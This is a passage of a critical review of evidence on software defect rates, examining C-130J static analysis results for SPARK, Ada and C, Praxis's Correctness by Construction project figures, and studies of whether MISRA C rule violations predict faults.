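The claims about SPARK, Ada and C come from a different source. Granville and Harrison (1998), in *Use of Static Code Analysis to Support the Safety Certification of Airborne Software*, explain that the ministry wanted a third party to assess the aircraft's safety-critical software. More than 25 suppliers had contributed systems to the aircraft, using various methods and languages. The British company Aerosystems International did the static analysis, and Harrison wrote a report on it in 1999. German and Mooney (2001), in *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt*, cite that report, but most readers know the results through Praxis.

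In Amey's account, the analysts found significant errors, some of them potentially dangerous, in code that had already been certified to Level A. SPARK code had 10% of the residual errors of full Ada, and Ada had 10% of the residual errors of C. Proving properties of the SPARK code against Lockheed's requirement tables also cost less than weaker analysis of the other code. This independent result suggests that SPARK makes later checking cheaper, though Amey gives no hours or prices.

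In a later newsgroup post, Amey (2004) wrote that Ada had about a tenth of the error rate of C-based languages, and that SPARK's rate was "significantly lower" than Ada's. In another, Amey wrote that C code had ten times as many errors as Ada on average and a hundred times as many as SPARK. Both posts refer readers to an article by Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence research company that advised the ministry on certification.

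German's article, which appeared in the US defence software magazine CrossTalk (2003), gives the number of anomalies per thousand lines of code:

| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (generated automatically) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (generated automatically) |
| PL/M | not given | 20 | not given |
| Lucol | not given | 12.5 | not given |
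| SPARK | not given | 4 | not given |

SPARK has the lowest rate in the table, but the figures do not match the tenfold ratios. Starting from 4 anomalies in SPARK, a tenfold increase at each step would give 40 for Ada and 400 for C. The averages are 25 for Ada and between 26 and 167 for C.

| Comparison | Ratio in German's figures | Ratio claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Average Ada to SPARK | 6.3 | 10 |
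| Average C to average Ada | 1.0 to 6.7 | 10 |
| Average C to SPARK | 6.5 to 42 | 100 |
| Worst C to worst Ada | 10 | none |
| Best Ada to SPARK | 1.2 | none |

Only the worst C program exceeds 400 anomalies per thousand lines, with 500. At the lower end of its average range, C is almost level with Ada, and the best C program has half as many anomalies as the average Ada program.

This does not prove that Amey invented or misremembered the ratios. German's figures come from "various programs", possibly including other aircraft, while Amey refers only to the C-130J. Harrison's report may also have counted only the more serious errors, since Amey writes of "residual errors" and German of anomalies. If so, the ratios could be right for those errors. But German's article, which Amey cited as a source, does not support the hundredfold figure.

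Martyn Thomas, the co-founder of Praxis, once misremembered the range as 4 to 250 anomalies per thousand lines. In German's table, the highest rate is 500 per thousand lines, and 250 is the number of lines of SPARK code per anomaly.

### What counted as an anomaly, and when

Dewi Daniels helped to analyse the C-130J software in 1995, while working for the engineering firm Lloyd's Register. He then spent six months at Lockheed's factory helping to write the software safety case, the documented argument that the software is safe enough to fly. In *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Daniels (2014) warned readers to be careful with the results. He is unlikely to be biased against SPARK, because he had earlier helped to develop its checking tool and later worked for Praxis.

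Daniels remembered about seven categories of anomaly, ranging from faults that affected flight safety to spelling mistakes in the documents. According to German's article in CrossTalk, about 1% of anomalies had safety implications. At that rate, about eight of the roughly 800 anomalies in a 200,000-line SPARK program would matter for safety. German does not give the 1% separately for each language, so SPARK's advantage in safety could be smaller or larger than its advantage in the table, depending on whether the share of serious anomalies was higher or lower in SPARK than in the other languages.

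The analysts also examined much of the code before its developers had finished testing it. In a second message, *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) called QinetiQ's analysis flawed and mentioned time pressure. According to the Praxis brochure, the analysis came after the aircraft was certified. Both accounts may be right about different parts of the work, but the aircraft did not fly until April 1996, so the code that Daniels analysed in 1995 cannot all have been finished and certified.

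This weakens the claim about residual errors, those that remain after the developer's own checks, because testing might have caught some of the faults the analysts recorded. The comparison between languages could also be unfair if the analysts saw one supplier's code early in development and another's near the end. Daniels does not say which programs they analysed early, so there is no way to tell whether the timing helped or hurt SPARK.

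Early analysis may also explain why the SPARK rate of 4 is higher than Praxis's figures for its own projects, which Daniels puts at under 1 defect per thousand lines after delivery. The C-130J figure includes documentation mistakes and problems in code still under development, so, as Daniels points out, both numbers can be correct.

### Language, supplier and task

Daniels also recalled that the aircraft had only one SPARK program, the mission computer software. German's article lists SPARK's rate as an average and describes it as consistent, but if Daniels is right, the C-130J average comes from a single program by a single company. One program cannot show how much SPARK results vary, and results in the other languages varied widely, with a factor of 40 between the best and worst C programs.

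The worst C program shows how a supplier can affect the result. Its code did not match its design, and its design did not match its requirements. Daniels understood that Lockheed cancelled the contract and bought the part from another company. A team that did not follow its own design would probably have done badly in any language. Lockheed, by contrast, had careful requirements, experienced engineers and a direct interest in the whole aircraft's success.

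The tasks differed as well. The systems in German's study included flight controls, engine controls, radio altimeters and anti-skid brakes, and ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines. The mission computer mostly moved data between devices through simple, separate functions. A brake controller that must react to a skidding wheel within milliseconds may be harder to get right. Criticality could also have mattered, since developers may take more care over functions whose failure is most dangerous, though the analysts found no such effect between Level A and Level B.

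The method of checking may have favoured SPARK. Lockheed had already run flow analysis on its SPARK code, so most of the mistakes that flow analysis finds had been fixed before the evaluation. The evaluators then used static analysis, and a program that has passed one kind of check will naturally do well on a similar one. A comparison based on failures in service would avoid this problem, but German doesn't provide one.

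The analysts may also have had more to record in C. German mentions a list of about 220 suggested rules for safety-critical C, against roughly 80 for Ada 83. If the analysts counted every broken rule as an anomaly, C code could be faulted under nearly three times as many rules. The analysis tool MALPAS, which Daniels used, could not represent pointers, so engineers had to remove them from C code before analysing it.

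Automatically generated code is a closer comparison for SPARK than the averages are, because Lockheed's programmers built the SPARK software from templates with the help of scripts, which gave it some of the regularity of generated code. The best Ada program, which came from a code generator, had 4.8 anomalies per thousand lines, only 20% more than SPARK. The best C program, also generated, had 12.5. This suggests that much of the gap between hand-written Ada and SPARK could come from regular, repetitive construction. However, the comparison is between individual programs, with no information about what each one did.

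Despite these problems, the analysis is better evidence than most published figures for SPARK. The customer commissioned it, and wanted safe aircraft rather than sales of SPARK tools. The same ministry programme covered code from many suppliers in several languages, which removes some of the differences that arise when companies count their own defects. At least two firms seem to have done the work, so there was probably no single evaluator, but they were checking code that others had written. German puts the average cost of such an analysis at under $13 million for an aircraft, or less than 0.4% of development cost. Daniels, despite his reservations, thought the results clearly showed a much lower defect rate for the SPARK program than for the average Ada program, and a much lower rate for Ada than for C.

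### Level A and Level B

The analysts found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. DO-178B sets 66 objectives for Level A and 65 for Level B, and the main addition at Level A is MC/DC testing. Amey concluded that the result raises questions about whether MC/DC is effective. The finding is convenient for SPARK's promoters, because the language's main commercial benefit on the C-130J was cheaper MC/DC testing.

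The finding does show that static analysis can find problems that remain after strict testing. German reports surprising amounts of dead code, which can never run or serves no requirement, at both levels, although coverage testing should expose most of it.

But the result is weaker evidence against MC/DC itself. If the analysts looked at Level A programs before the MC/DC tests had finished, they could not have seen the full effect of those tests. Many of the anomalies were also of kinds that no test would reveal, such as mistakes in documents. Only about 1% of anomalies affected safety, so MC/DC could have halved the number of dangerous faults and barely changed the total. The lack of statistical significance may also mean only that there were too few programs to show a difference. Rates ran from 4 to 500 per thousand lines, so even a twofold gap between Level A and Level B would be hard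 to detect.

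## SHOLIS, MULTOS and other projects reported by Praxis

A customer developed the C-130J software, but Praxis also published figures for systems it built itself. It used these figures to promote Correctness by Construction, its development process, which combines formal specification, SPARK, review and system testing. Anthony Hall, who developed the process with colleagues at Praxis, claims that it produces fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code, at a rate of up to about 30 lines a day.

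The main evidence is a list of five projects in *Recent results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK* (Chapman, 2005). The first five columns below give Praxis's figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Project | Year | Lines | Lines per day | Defects per thousand lines | Implied defects | 95% interval for the density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDIS, air traffic information | 1992 | 197,000 | 12.8 | 0.75 | 148 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
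| SHOLIS, helicopter limits for ships | 1997 | 27,000 | 7.0 | 0.22 | 6 | 0.08 to 0.48 |
| MULTOS CA, smart-card certificates | 1999 | 100,000 | 28.0 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| SAWCS, naval stores management | 2001 | 39,000 | 11.0 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| Tokeneer, access control | 2003 | 10,000 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 to 0.37 |

Four of the densities rest on six defects or fewer, so they are less precise than they look. If defects come to light independently and at random, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For MULTOS, a true average of 10.2 defects would produce four or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and a true average of 1.1 would produce four or more equally rarely. Over 100 thousand lines, these limits give 0.01 to 0.10 defects per thousand lines. This interval accounts for chance in how many defects surfaced, but not for defects that nobody was likely to run into.

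Jones and Thomas write that Praxis steadily reduced its defect levels, and the densities fall from 0.75 to zero over eleven years. The drop after CDIS is too large to be chance. The last three projects cannot be ranked reliably, because their intervals overlap almost completely. Tokeneer was so small that its zero is compatible with an underlying density higher than SHOLIS's 0.22.

### What the five projects have in common

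In another set of slides from 2005, Chapman defines a defect as any error in a document, design, manual or piece of code that engineers have delivered or placed under change control. The published densities count only defects found after delivery. By this definition, the two mistakes in Tokeneer's user manual should count if SPRE's independent testing took place after delivery. Tokeneer's density would then be 0.2, about the same as SHOLIS's.

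Although the definition is wide in one way, it excludes errors in a formal specification that the customer has approved. The specification determines what the software ought to do, so correcting it counts as a change of requirements. Jones and Thomas give this as a reason why Praxis could offer free warranties, since an agreed formal specification let both sides tell an error from a new request. A buyer who cares whether the system does what its users need would want the number of these corrections as well as the number of defects.

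Praxis repaired defects in CDIS, SHOLIS and MULTOS at no charge under warranty. A company that expected many defects would be unwise to offer this, so the warranties are some evidence of quality beyond Praxis's own defect counts. But Jones and Thomas add that the risk was smaller than it seems, because a warranty lapsed if the client changed the software or hired another company to extend it. Customers of the other two projects had no free repairs to claim, so they perhaps had less reason to report small defects.

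The projects also differed in how long users had to find defects. By 2005 CDIS had existed for 13 years, while Tokeneer had existed for two and had no users. Kan estimates that most defects in an application take about two years to surface, which suggests that defects in the older projects had had time to do so. But the software also has to be in use, and when Praxis's engineers described SHOLIS in 2000, the navy was still deciding whether to use it.

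Productivity varies more than fivefold across the five projects, and it doesn't rise with the amount of SPARK or proof. SHOLIS had the most thorough proof work and the lowest productivity, at 7.0 lines a day. That is no better than the average of seven to eight lines a day that the NSA reported for its own projects. Tokeneer looks five times as productive against the same baseline, so the apparent gain depends on which Praxis project is compared.

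Chapman states in the slides that SPARK projects can deliver 0.1 or fewer defects per thousand lines, and that projects following the Personal and Team Software Processes can also do so. Those processes train engineers to measure and review their own work, and do not prescribe a language.

Chapman ended by challenging buyers of critical software to demand fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines, a price below $100 a line, and a warranty. A price of $100 a line would bring in $2,800 per person-day at the speed of MULTOS but $700 at the speed of SHOLIS, which leaves much less for salaries, overheads and repairs. The offer may therefore have been comfortable for one kind of system and risky for another, even for the same company.

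Croxford also cites outside support, reporting in the same slides that a US task force on secure software identified only three effective practices for producing software with few defects: Correctness by Construction, the Team Software Process and Cleanroom, another disciplined development method. *Processes to Produce Secure Software*, edited by Redwine and Davis (2004), collects the papers contributed to the group. Hall and Chapman wrote the one on Correctness by Construction. Davis wrote the one on the Team Software Process and worked for the institute that promotes it. The endorsement shows that people in the field took the method seriously, but its promoters supplied much of the material.

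### SHOLIS and the efficiency of proof

SHOLIS shows a ship's crew whether it is safe for a helicopter to take off or land. It compares sensor readings with the limits for that type of helicopter and gives a warning when conditions exceed them. Praxis wrote the software as a subcontractor on a UK Ministry of Defence project, under a standard that required formal specification and proof. About eight engineers worked on it.

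*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports the SHOLIS results. King was at the University of York, and the three co-authors worked for Praxis. The program had 27,000 lines of Ada and 74,000 lines of SPARK contracts. Praxis's engineers proved that run-time errors could not occur anywhere in the SPARK code, and that the safety-critical parts met a specification written in Z. This required proving about 9,000 conditions, and a tool proved 6,800 of them automatically.

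The project took 19 person-years. That matches the company's figure of 7 lines a day, assuming about 203 working days per person-year and counting only the Ada code. Including the contracts would raise the figure to 26 lines a day.

The engineers recorded 330 faults before delivery, or 12 per thousand lines of Ada, counting any error in the specification, design or code that could have led to a fault in the delivered system. Six more were found after delivery. Even with SPARK and Z, the team made mistakes at a fairly ordinary rate, but it removed nearly all the known ones before delivery.

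An earlier paper on the same project, King and colleagues' *The Value of Verification* (1999), gives each activity's share of the faults and the effort. The last column combines these shares with the totals of 330 faults and about 3,860 person-days. Its figures are approximate because the earlier paper also counted clerical errors.

| Checking activity | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults per person-day |
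|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 0.55 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 0.19 |
| Proofs about the SPARK code | 5.5% | 4% | 0.12 |
| Integration test | 1% | 1% | 0.09 |
| Unit test (testing routines one by one) | 16% | 25% | 0.05 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.03 |

The Z proofs found as many faults as the unit tests in a tenth of the time. The order of the lower rows is less certain, because integration testing found only about three faults and acceptance testing about two, and one or two faults more or fewer could reverse it. David Mentré, in a message quoted by Ladkin (2016) in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, instead puts integration testing ahead of code proof and acceptance testing ahead of unit testing, based on the 2000 paper.

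**The number of faults an activity finds per day also depends on when it takes place.** If earlier checks have already removed some of the faults, the rate is:

**faults found per day = faults still present × share detected ÷ days spent**

Suppose a program has 100 faults, and two methods are applied in turn, each taking ten days and detecting half of the faults present. The first finds 50 faults, or 5 a day, and the second finds 25, or 2.5 a day. If the same methods were applied in the opposite order, their results would be reversed. A method used late will therefore look inefficient even if it is very good, and the faults it finds may be the ones that are hard to find.

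On SHOLIS this affected the code proofs most, because the engineers did most of them after a good deal of unit testing. The proofs still found faults at about twice the rate of unit testing. King and colleagues checked a sample of the faults found in unit testing and confirmed that proof would have exposed them too. Unit testing and code proof together found about 71 faults. If proof had come first and caught 80% of them in the same time, it would have found 0.37 faults a day instead of 0.12, and unit testing would have found only about 0.015 a day.

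Proof could not have replaced the tests entirely. Testing found faults in two small but critical calculations where SPARK's model of arithmetic was too simple to deal with rounding. Code proof mostly found overflows and similar errors that would have occurred only in very unlikely circumstances. But it also found one serious fault, in which a sequence of button presses put the system into an invalid state. A developer then reproduced this fault on the test equipment.

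King and colleagues acknowledge that the order of work favoured the Z proofs, because they were the first formal checking stage, although two teams had already reviewed the specification. Order played no part in a second comparison. While two engineers worked on the Z proofs, a separate Praxis team used the same specification to write about 300 pages of system tests. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four.

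This is the best evidence in the study, though the comparison is not quite even, because the provers were looking for faults while the test writers were mainly producing tests, which later found many faults. King and colleagues think the provers did better because they had to understand the specification more deeply. Of the 32 faults classified by type, ten were found because someone was thinking hard about what the specification meant, rather than because a proof failed.

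King and colleagues exclude the effort of writing the Z specification from their efficiency figure for the Z proofs, on the grounds that Praxis would have written it anyway. A company that normally writes its specifications in English would have to count at least part of that effort. Counting the whole specification phase, 5% of the project's effort, toward the proofs would cut their rate by two-thirds, to 0.18 faults found per day, about the same as system validation testing.

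King and colleagues caution that SHOLIS was a commercial development, not an experiment, and that they had not analysed how serious the faults were. They describe the evidence for code proof as less clear-cut than that for Z proof. Chapman, one of the four, made a stronger claim in the same year, that proof "of both Z and code" was significantly more cost-effective than traditional testing. The table does not support that for code, because system validation testing found faults faster than code proof did.

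The strongest result also has little to do with SPARK, because the Z proofs were about the specification. The engineers did them by hand, with some help from a tool, and a team planning to write the program in C could have done the same proofs and found the same 50 faults. SPARK contributed the code proofs, which took 4% of the effort and gave the team enough confidence to switch off Ada's normal run-time checks.

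Praxis revised its testing strategy after SHOLIS, because unit testing had taken a quarter of the effort and achieved little for it. By Tokeneer, the company had dropped module tests and relied on static analysis and system tests.

### The MULTOS certification authority

MULTOS is a smart card operating system that lets several applications share one card. To prevent forgeries, a central computer system called the certification authority issues signed digital certificates for cards and applications. Praxis built this system to the highest level of a European security standard. According to Croxford, that level is equivalent to EAL7 in the Common Criteria, and the system had to run for six months without stopping.

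Croxford's headline figures are 0.04 defects per thousand lines, 28 lines a day and a one-year warranty. Readers often meet these as results for SPARK, but Chapman reports that SPARK made up only about 30% of the software:

| Language | Share | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| SPARK | 30% | The security kernel |
| Ada 95 | 30% | Communications, databases and other infrastructure |
| C++ | 30% | The user interface |
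| C | 5% | Device drivers and some cryptography |
| SQL | 5% | Database procedures |

Praxis judged it impractical to write everything in SPARK, which at the time could not handle the graphical interface, the connection to Windows or concurrent tasks. The engineers deliberately placed the interface outside the tamper-proof area, kept application details out of it and checked all data from it, so that a mistake in the C++ code was unlikely to affect security.

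Neither Croxford nor Chapman reports which part contained the four defects. If all four were in the SPARK code, its density was about 0.13 per thousand lines, above Hall's limit of 0.1. If all four were in the other 70,000 lines, those lines had a density of 0.06. Wherever the defects were, the roughly 70,000 lines that were not SPARK had at most four reported defects, which is very low for a mixture of Ada, C++, C and SQL. The language cannot be the reason. The specification, the design, the testing, the people and light use are more likely reasons, since the customer ran only one copy of the system, for a fixed set of operations.

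The MULTOS productivity figure of 28 lines a day also covers the whole system, and interface code may be much quicker to write than a proved security kernel. The gap between MULTOS and SHOLIS, at 7 lines a day, could come partly from the small share of SPARK in MULTOS.

### CDIS and the outside researchers

CDIS gives information to the controllers who handle aircraft for London's airports. It is the only one of the five projects that outsiders studied with access to Praxis's own records, but it has the least to do with SPARK. Praxis finished it in 1992, two years before acquiring the company that owned SPARK, and Chapman notes that it was the only one of the five without strong static verification.

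Praxis wrote a formal specification of CDIS while still bidding for the contract, which led it to ask NATS, the air traffic service, more than 100 questions about what the requirements meant. Praxis then felt sure enough to bid for a project that cost more than its annual turnover, and promised to repair any major fault free of charge for five years. Jones and Thomas report that CDIS failed so rarely that NATS later asked Praxis to retrain its staff in how to restart it. The system had about 148 defects after delivery, but given how rarely it failed, most of them must have had little effect on the controllers.

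The two academics who examined the code and records were Shari Lawrence Pfleeger, then at Howard University, and Les Hatton. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997) warn in *Investigating the influence of formal methods* that people tend to think of evaluating a technology only after using it, which makes careful quantitative analysis difficult or impossible. They faced that problem with CDIS because nobody had built a second version without formal methods or planned a comparison in advance.

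Jones and Thomas report a favourable verdict with many reservations. King and colleagues cite the study as evidence that formal specification leads to simpler code that is easier to understand and maintain. A later commentary, *Comments on Formal Methods Application*, calls the results inconclusive. These descriptions are compatible, because the code could be simple and reliable even if no one could show that formal methods had made it so.

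Comparing the parts of CDIS with one another does not make up for the missing baseline, because Praxis used different notations for different kinds of work. It specified the main functions in a version of VDM, a formal specification language, described the user interface with state diagrams, and modelled the local network in a notation for communicating processes. If the network code had more faults than the code for the main functions, the notation might be the cause, or network code might just be harder to write. The parts also shared engineers, managers, testers and a company culture, so good habits learned from the formal parts could have improved the informal ones and hidden a real benefit of formal methods.

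The study is still more useful than the company's table, because it came from people who did not sell the method and could see the records. Their results were also more cautious than anything Praxis published about itself. Without CDIS, the pooled figure for the other four projects would be 12 defects in 176,000 lines, or 0.07 per thousand, which fits the claim of fewer than 0.1. Adding CDIS raises it to 0.43. CDIS provides little evidence about SPARK, but it belongs in any estimate of what Praxis's formal specifications achieved.

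### iFACTS

The largest test of the method came later, when NATS hired the same company, by then called Altran UK, to develop iFACTS, a newer air traffic control system. Altran delivered it using Z and SPARK. The repeat business is a good sign, because NATS had years of experience with CDIS. Jones and Thomas recall someone objecting at a NATS meeting before the contract that if the regulator received SPARK code and formal proofs for iFACTS, it might always demand such strong evidence.

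Neither Jones and Thomas nor Ladkin gives a defect density or a productivity figure for iFACTS. Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, reports that the company regularly estimated the reliability its delivered products had achieved, and was still doing so for iFACTS about a decade earlier. The software engineer Derek Jones had asked for evidence that following a process leads to reliable code, and Ladkin replied that the evidence lies in the entire project histories of Praxis and its successors.

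Those histories may well contain good evidence, but few people outside the company can check them, and memory is a poor substitute. For example, Ladkin recalls that engineers belatedly discovered two bugs in Tokeneer, although the count had reached five by 2011. A list of iFACTS defects by date and severity, with hours of operation, would be far more informative than all five densities in the 2005 table, because iFACTS has real users and much more exposure than Tokeneer or SHOLIS.

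### Converting code to SPARK after testing

Chapman's paper of 2000 describes four projects: SHOLIS, MULTOS, the C-130J and an unnamed one that it calls "less successful". The fourth project was to build a real-time control system at the highest safety level. The developers drew object-oriented designs in a software tool, which then generated Ada code. They chose SPARK to satisfy the regulator, but planned to convert the Ada into SPARK only after testing it.

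At first they reported rapid progress. The trouble came when they began to integrate the software and convert it:

- The code generator had put all the program's data at one global level, so that any routine could reach any of it. Good SPARK design does the opposite and hides data inside modules, which keeps contracts short.
- Some of the generated code broke SPARK's rules outright, so the developers had to change code they had already tested.
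- The designers regarded these late changes as distortions of their design.

Progress slowed, and the integrated system did not meet its requirements. When Chapman wrote, the project was reconsidering what the system should do.

Chapman concludes that converting finished code to SPARK is ill-advised, and that a project should adopt the language early enough to influence its design. This is plausible, because if a routine may touch 200 global variables, its contract must account for all of them, as must the contract of every routine that calls it. But conversion would not normally cause a system to fail to meet its requirements, as this one did. The project may have had poor requirements or a poor design, and would perhaps have failed in plain Ada too.

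Other late analyses were also expensive. Engineers checked the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor after its American developer wrote it without a formal specification. According to Jones and Thomas, the analysis ran from 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million for about 100,000 lines, or £70 a line. Much of the cost came from translating the design documents into mathematics by hand. Chapman's slides also list the Chinook HC2 helicopter's software as a complete failure of late analysis.

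Praxis had a commercial reason to stress this lesson, since it sold a method for checking code as engineers write it. Analysing code after it is written clearly works in some cases. Converting one C-130J module to SPARK exposed a fault that testing had missed, and the Ministry of Defence's study, which Praxis often quoted, also examined finished code. Checking existing code for faults seems feasible, but turning a large finished program into provable SPARK is much harder.

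The failed project is the only one in these accounts, and Chapman gives no size, cost or defect count for it, so it can't be included in any average. None of the five projects in the company's table failed, and the table leaves out other work, such as the protection system for a radiotherapy machine that Jones and Thomas mention. Jones and Thomas set out to be frank about drawbacks, but the setbacks they report for Praxis are mostly commercial: nervous customers, a lack of tools, and no further NSA contracts or tool sales after Tokeneer. Nobody has published the number of SPARK projects that ran late, gave up on proof or switched to another language, so the five defect densities can't be turned into a success rate.

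## Whether breaking MISRA C rules predicts faults

MISRA C has no counterpart to Praxis's table of five projects. Companies that sell checking tools say that following the rules reduces defects and cost, but none appears to have published a defect density or a cost for a MISRA C project next to a baseline. QA Systems, in *Automated Coding Standards Compliance for C/C++*, claims that early checking reduces the risk of over-runs and shortens the time to market, but gives no figures for either. In *Agentic AI for a Zero-Accident Future*, Koide, Mochimaru and Sawai report that their company, Woven by Toyota, expects to save several million dollars with a tool that automatically corrected about 80% of the MISRA violations in automotive software in a trial. That saving would come from making compliance cheaper, so it doesn't show that the violations were harmful.

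The vendors' claim is based on the assumption that code that breaks the rules has more faults than code that follows them. Researchers can test a version of this assumption by checking whether faults occur where programmers broke the rules.

### One major bug for every 30 violations

The best-known number linking violations to bugs comes from a trial. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a fatal crash in a Toyota Camry, in which the plaintiffs blamed the software that controls the throttle. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University testified for them as a software expert. According to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), Koopman cited a paper by a Toyota employee, Kawana, as showing that every 30 rule violations come with an average of three minor bugs and one major bug. Another expert, Michael Barr, had counted 81,514 violations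 of the 2004 edition of MISRA C in the throttle software:

**81,514 ÷ 30 ≈ 2,717 major bugs**

Koopman told the jury that this was not an exact count, "but it is not ten". In *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, Koopman (2014) explains that the ratio came from Toyota's infotainment software, which runs the radio and screens. Engine control software has different programmers, tests and typical mistakes, so the ratio may not apply to it. Others soon cited the ratio without its origin. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) called it an industry metric, and PVS-Studio, which sells an analysis tool, repeated it as an estimate.

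The prediction also depends on which rules the analyst checks. NASA had earlier checked the throttle software against 35 MISRA rules that its tools could easily handle, and found 7,134 violations. Most involved macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands before translating the program. Dividing NASA's count by 30 gives a prediction of about 238 major bugs, less than a tenth of Koopman's figure.

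### Two projects at NXP

Cathal Boogerd of Delft University of Technology and Leon Moonen of Simula Research Laboratory in Norway tested whether breaking MISRA C rules predicts faults in two projects at the chip maker NXP. They chose both projects partly for the quality of their records. Neither team had used a coding standard, which also helped, because developers who followed the rules would have removed the violations being studied.

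Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, studied the driver for a small card that lets a phone receive television. The driver had about 91,000 lines of C, and they analysed 214 versions from August 2006 to June 2007. The programmers had broken 72 of the 141 rules in MISRA C:2004.

Boogerd and Moonen first compared whole versions. For each version, they counted open problem reports and violations of each rule per thousand lines of code, then checked whether the two densities rose and fell together. No rule showed a significant relation while the developers were mainly adding features. Once the developers turned to fixing faults, 40 rules showed a positive relation, 9 a negative one and 23 no clear relation.

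Many of the positive results mean little. Seventeen of the 40 rules have exactly the same correlation, including one that the programmers broke only once in the project's history. This is probably because the number of violations of these rules hardly changed during the fixing phase. Their density fell because the program grew, while the fault density fell because the team was fixing faults. For example, one violation in 90,000 lines is a density of 0.0111 per thousand lines, but if the program grows to 95,000 lines, the density falls to 0.0105 even if nobody has touched the offending line.

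To avoid this problem, Boogerd and Moonen also traced faults to individual lines:

1. A commercial checker listed every violation in every version, with its file, line and rule.
2. NXP's records linked each problem report to the changes that fixed it, which showed which lines each fix had changed or deleted.
3. The researchers followed each violation from version to version until someone changed or deleted its line, or the project ended.
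4. If the change was part of a fix, they counted the violation as a hit. Any other change counted as a miss, and so did surviving to the end.

A hit rate means little without knowing how often a random guess would succeed. Fixes had involved 17% of the more than 300,000 lines that existed at some point in the project, so someone marking lines at random would be right 17% of the time. If a rule has *n* violations, the chance that random marking scores exactly *k* hits is:

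**P(k hits) = C(n, k) × 0.17^k × 0.83^(n − k)**

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* lines from *n*. For example, rule 14.2, which forbids statements that do nothing, had 258 violations. About 67 of them (26%) were hits, compared with 44 expected by chance.

Boogerd and Moonen concluded that, in this program, 9 of the 72 rules predicted faulty lines better than chance, and that 29 rules had no violations on lines that later needed fixing. Across all rules, only 5% to 6% of violations were on such lines, about a third of the rate for lines marked at random. By the same formula, 28 rules did significantly worse than random.

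The count of nine rules that beat chance is too high. Four of them had only two violations each, one of which was a hit. The researchers calculated that random marking would score one hit or fewer 97% of the time, which passed their 95% threshold. They should have calculated how often random marking would score one hit or more, which is 1 − 0.83², or 31% of the time. So at most five rules beat chance, and testing 72 rules at a 5% threshold could produce three or four successes by luck.

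### The second project and how far the results agreed

Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, repeated the work on a component of NXP's television software, using about 40 releases from June 2006 to April 2007. The code was older and more mature, and only 17% of the files changed during the project. The programmers had broken 88 rules, and 30% of all lines contained a violation. One rule, apparently the one against C++-style comments, accounted for 83% of the violations.

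Boogerd and Moonen found no overall relation between violation density and fault density across releases. They report a negative relation for 15 rules and a positive one for 10, although their table marks 15 as positive. They suggest that a negative relation could arise even if the rule does no harm. For example, if a developer adds a forbidden C++-style comment each time a fault is fixed, violations rise as faults fall.

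Within a release, files with more violations did not generally have more faults, so the researchers looked only at the rules that did best in the line-by-line test. Among changed files with at least one violation of these rules, violation density explained only 5% of the variation in fault density in the first release and 11% in a later one. These figures overstate the link, because the researchers had picked the rules for their success at matching the same faults.

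In the line-by-line test, 10 rules did better than chance. The test was again too lenient, because it passed rules with no hits when applied to the whole project. But restricting it to changed files removed 18 doubtful rules. Three of the 10 concern conversions between number types. An architect on the project recognised these as related to known faults, and the team was already correcting them. The architect considered the other seven less harmful.

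The projects agreed that a few rules are useful and most are not, but they disagreed about which:

| Rule in MISRA C:2004 | Phone television driver | Television component (changed files) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1, declare functions before using them | 27% of 56, better than chance | 14% of 35, better |
| 12.13, don't mix `++` or `--` with other operators | 28% of 36, better | 27% of 15, better |
| 14.2, no statements that do nothing | 26% of 258, better | 2% of 770, no better |
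| 12.7, no bit operations on signed numbers | 24% of 91, better | 6% of 734, no better |
| 10.1, no risky implicit integer conversions | 11% of 516, worse | 15% of about 1,000, better |

Rules 8.1 and 12.13 appear in both projects' lists, though Boogerd and Moonen write that only rule 8.1 did well in both. Lists of nine and ten rules drawn at random from about 80 would share one rule on average, so sharing two is poor evidence that any rule predicts faults everywhere. Both projects came from the same company and used the same checker. Results from unrelated companies would probably differ at least as much as the results of these two projects.

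Boogerd and Moonen mention one comparable study, by Basalaj, which ranked 18 projects by their warnings from a C++ checker and by their known faults. Basalaj reported only the 12 types of warning for which the rankings agreed. The checker had nearly 900 types, so luck could easily have produced 12 matches.

### Noisy rules and the risk of repairs

In *Language subsetting in an industrial context* (2005), Les Hatton, one of the two academics who had examined CDIS, checked the 1998 and 2004 editions of MISRA C against the same seven commercial packages. These totalled about 135,000 lines and included a racing car control system, an engine management system and a television set-top box. The 2004 edition was supposed to produce fewer pointless warnings, and it produced 29% fewer false positives. Hatton called this disappointing, and estimated that the 2004 rules still gave about 35 false positives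 for each real fault, compared with 50 for the 1998 rules.

Hatton calculated these ratios without inspecting the warnings. His earlier work had found that typical commercial C has about 8 detectable faults per thousand lines of a kind known to cause failures. The calculation assumes that the MISRA rules catch all of these faults and that every other warning is a false positive. The true ratio could be worse if the rules miss some faults, or better if some of the other warnings point to real problems not yet linked to failures.

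At 35 to 1, the packages had nearly 290 warnings per thousand lines. Toyota's throttle program had about 296,000 lines, including header files, according to Koopman's slides, so the 81,514 violations Barr reported come to 275 per thousand. By this measure, Toyota's code was about average for the commercial C that Hatton tested. The C-130J analysts used other criteria and recorded averages of 26 to 167 anomalies per thousand lines of C.

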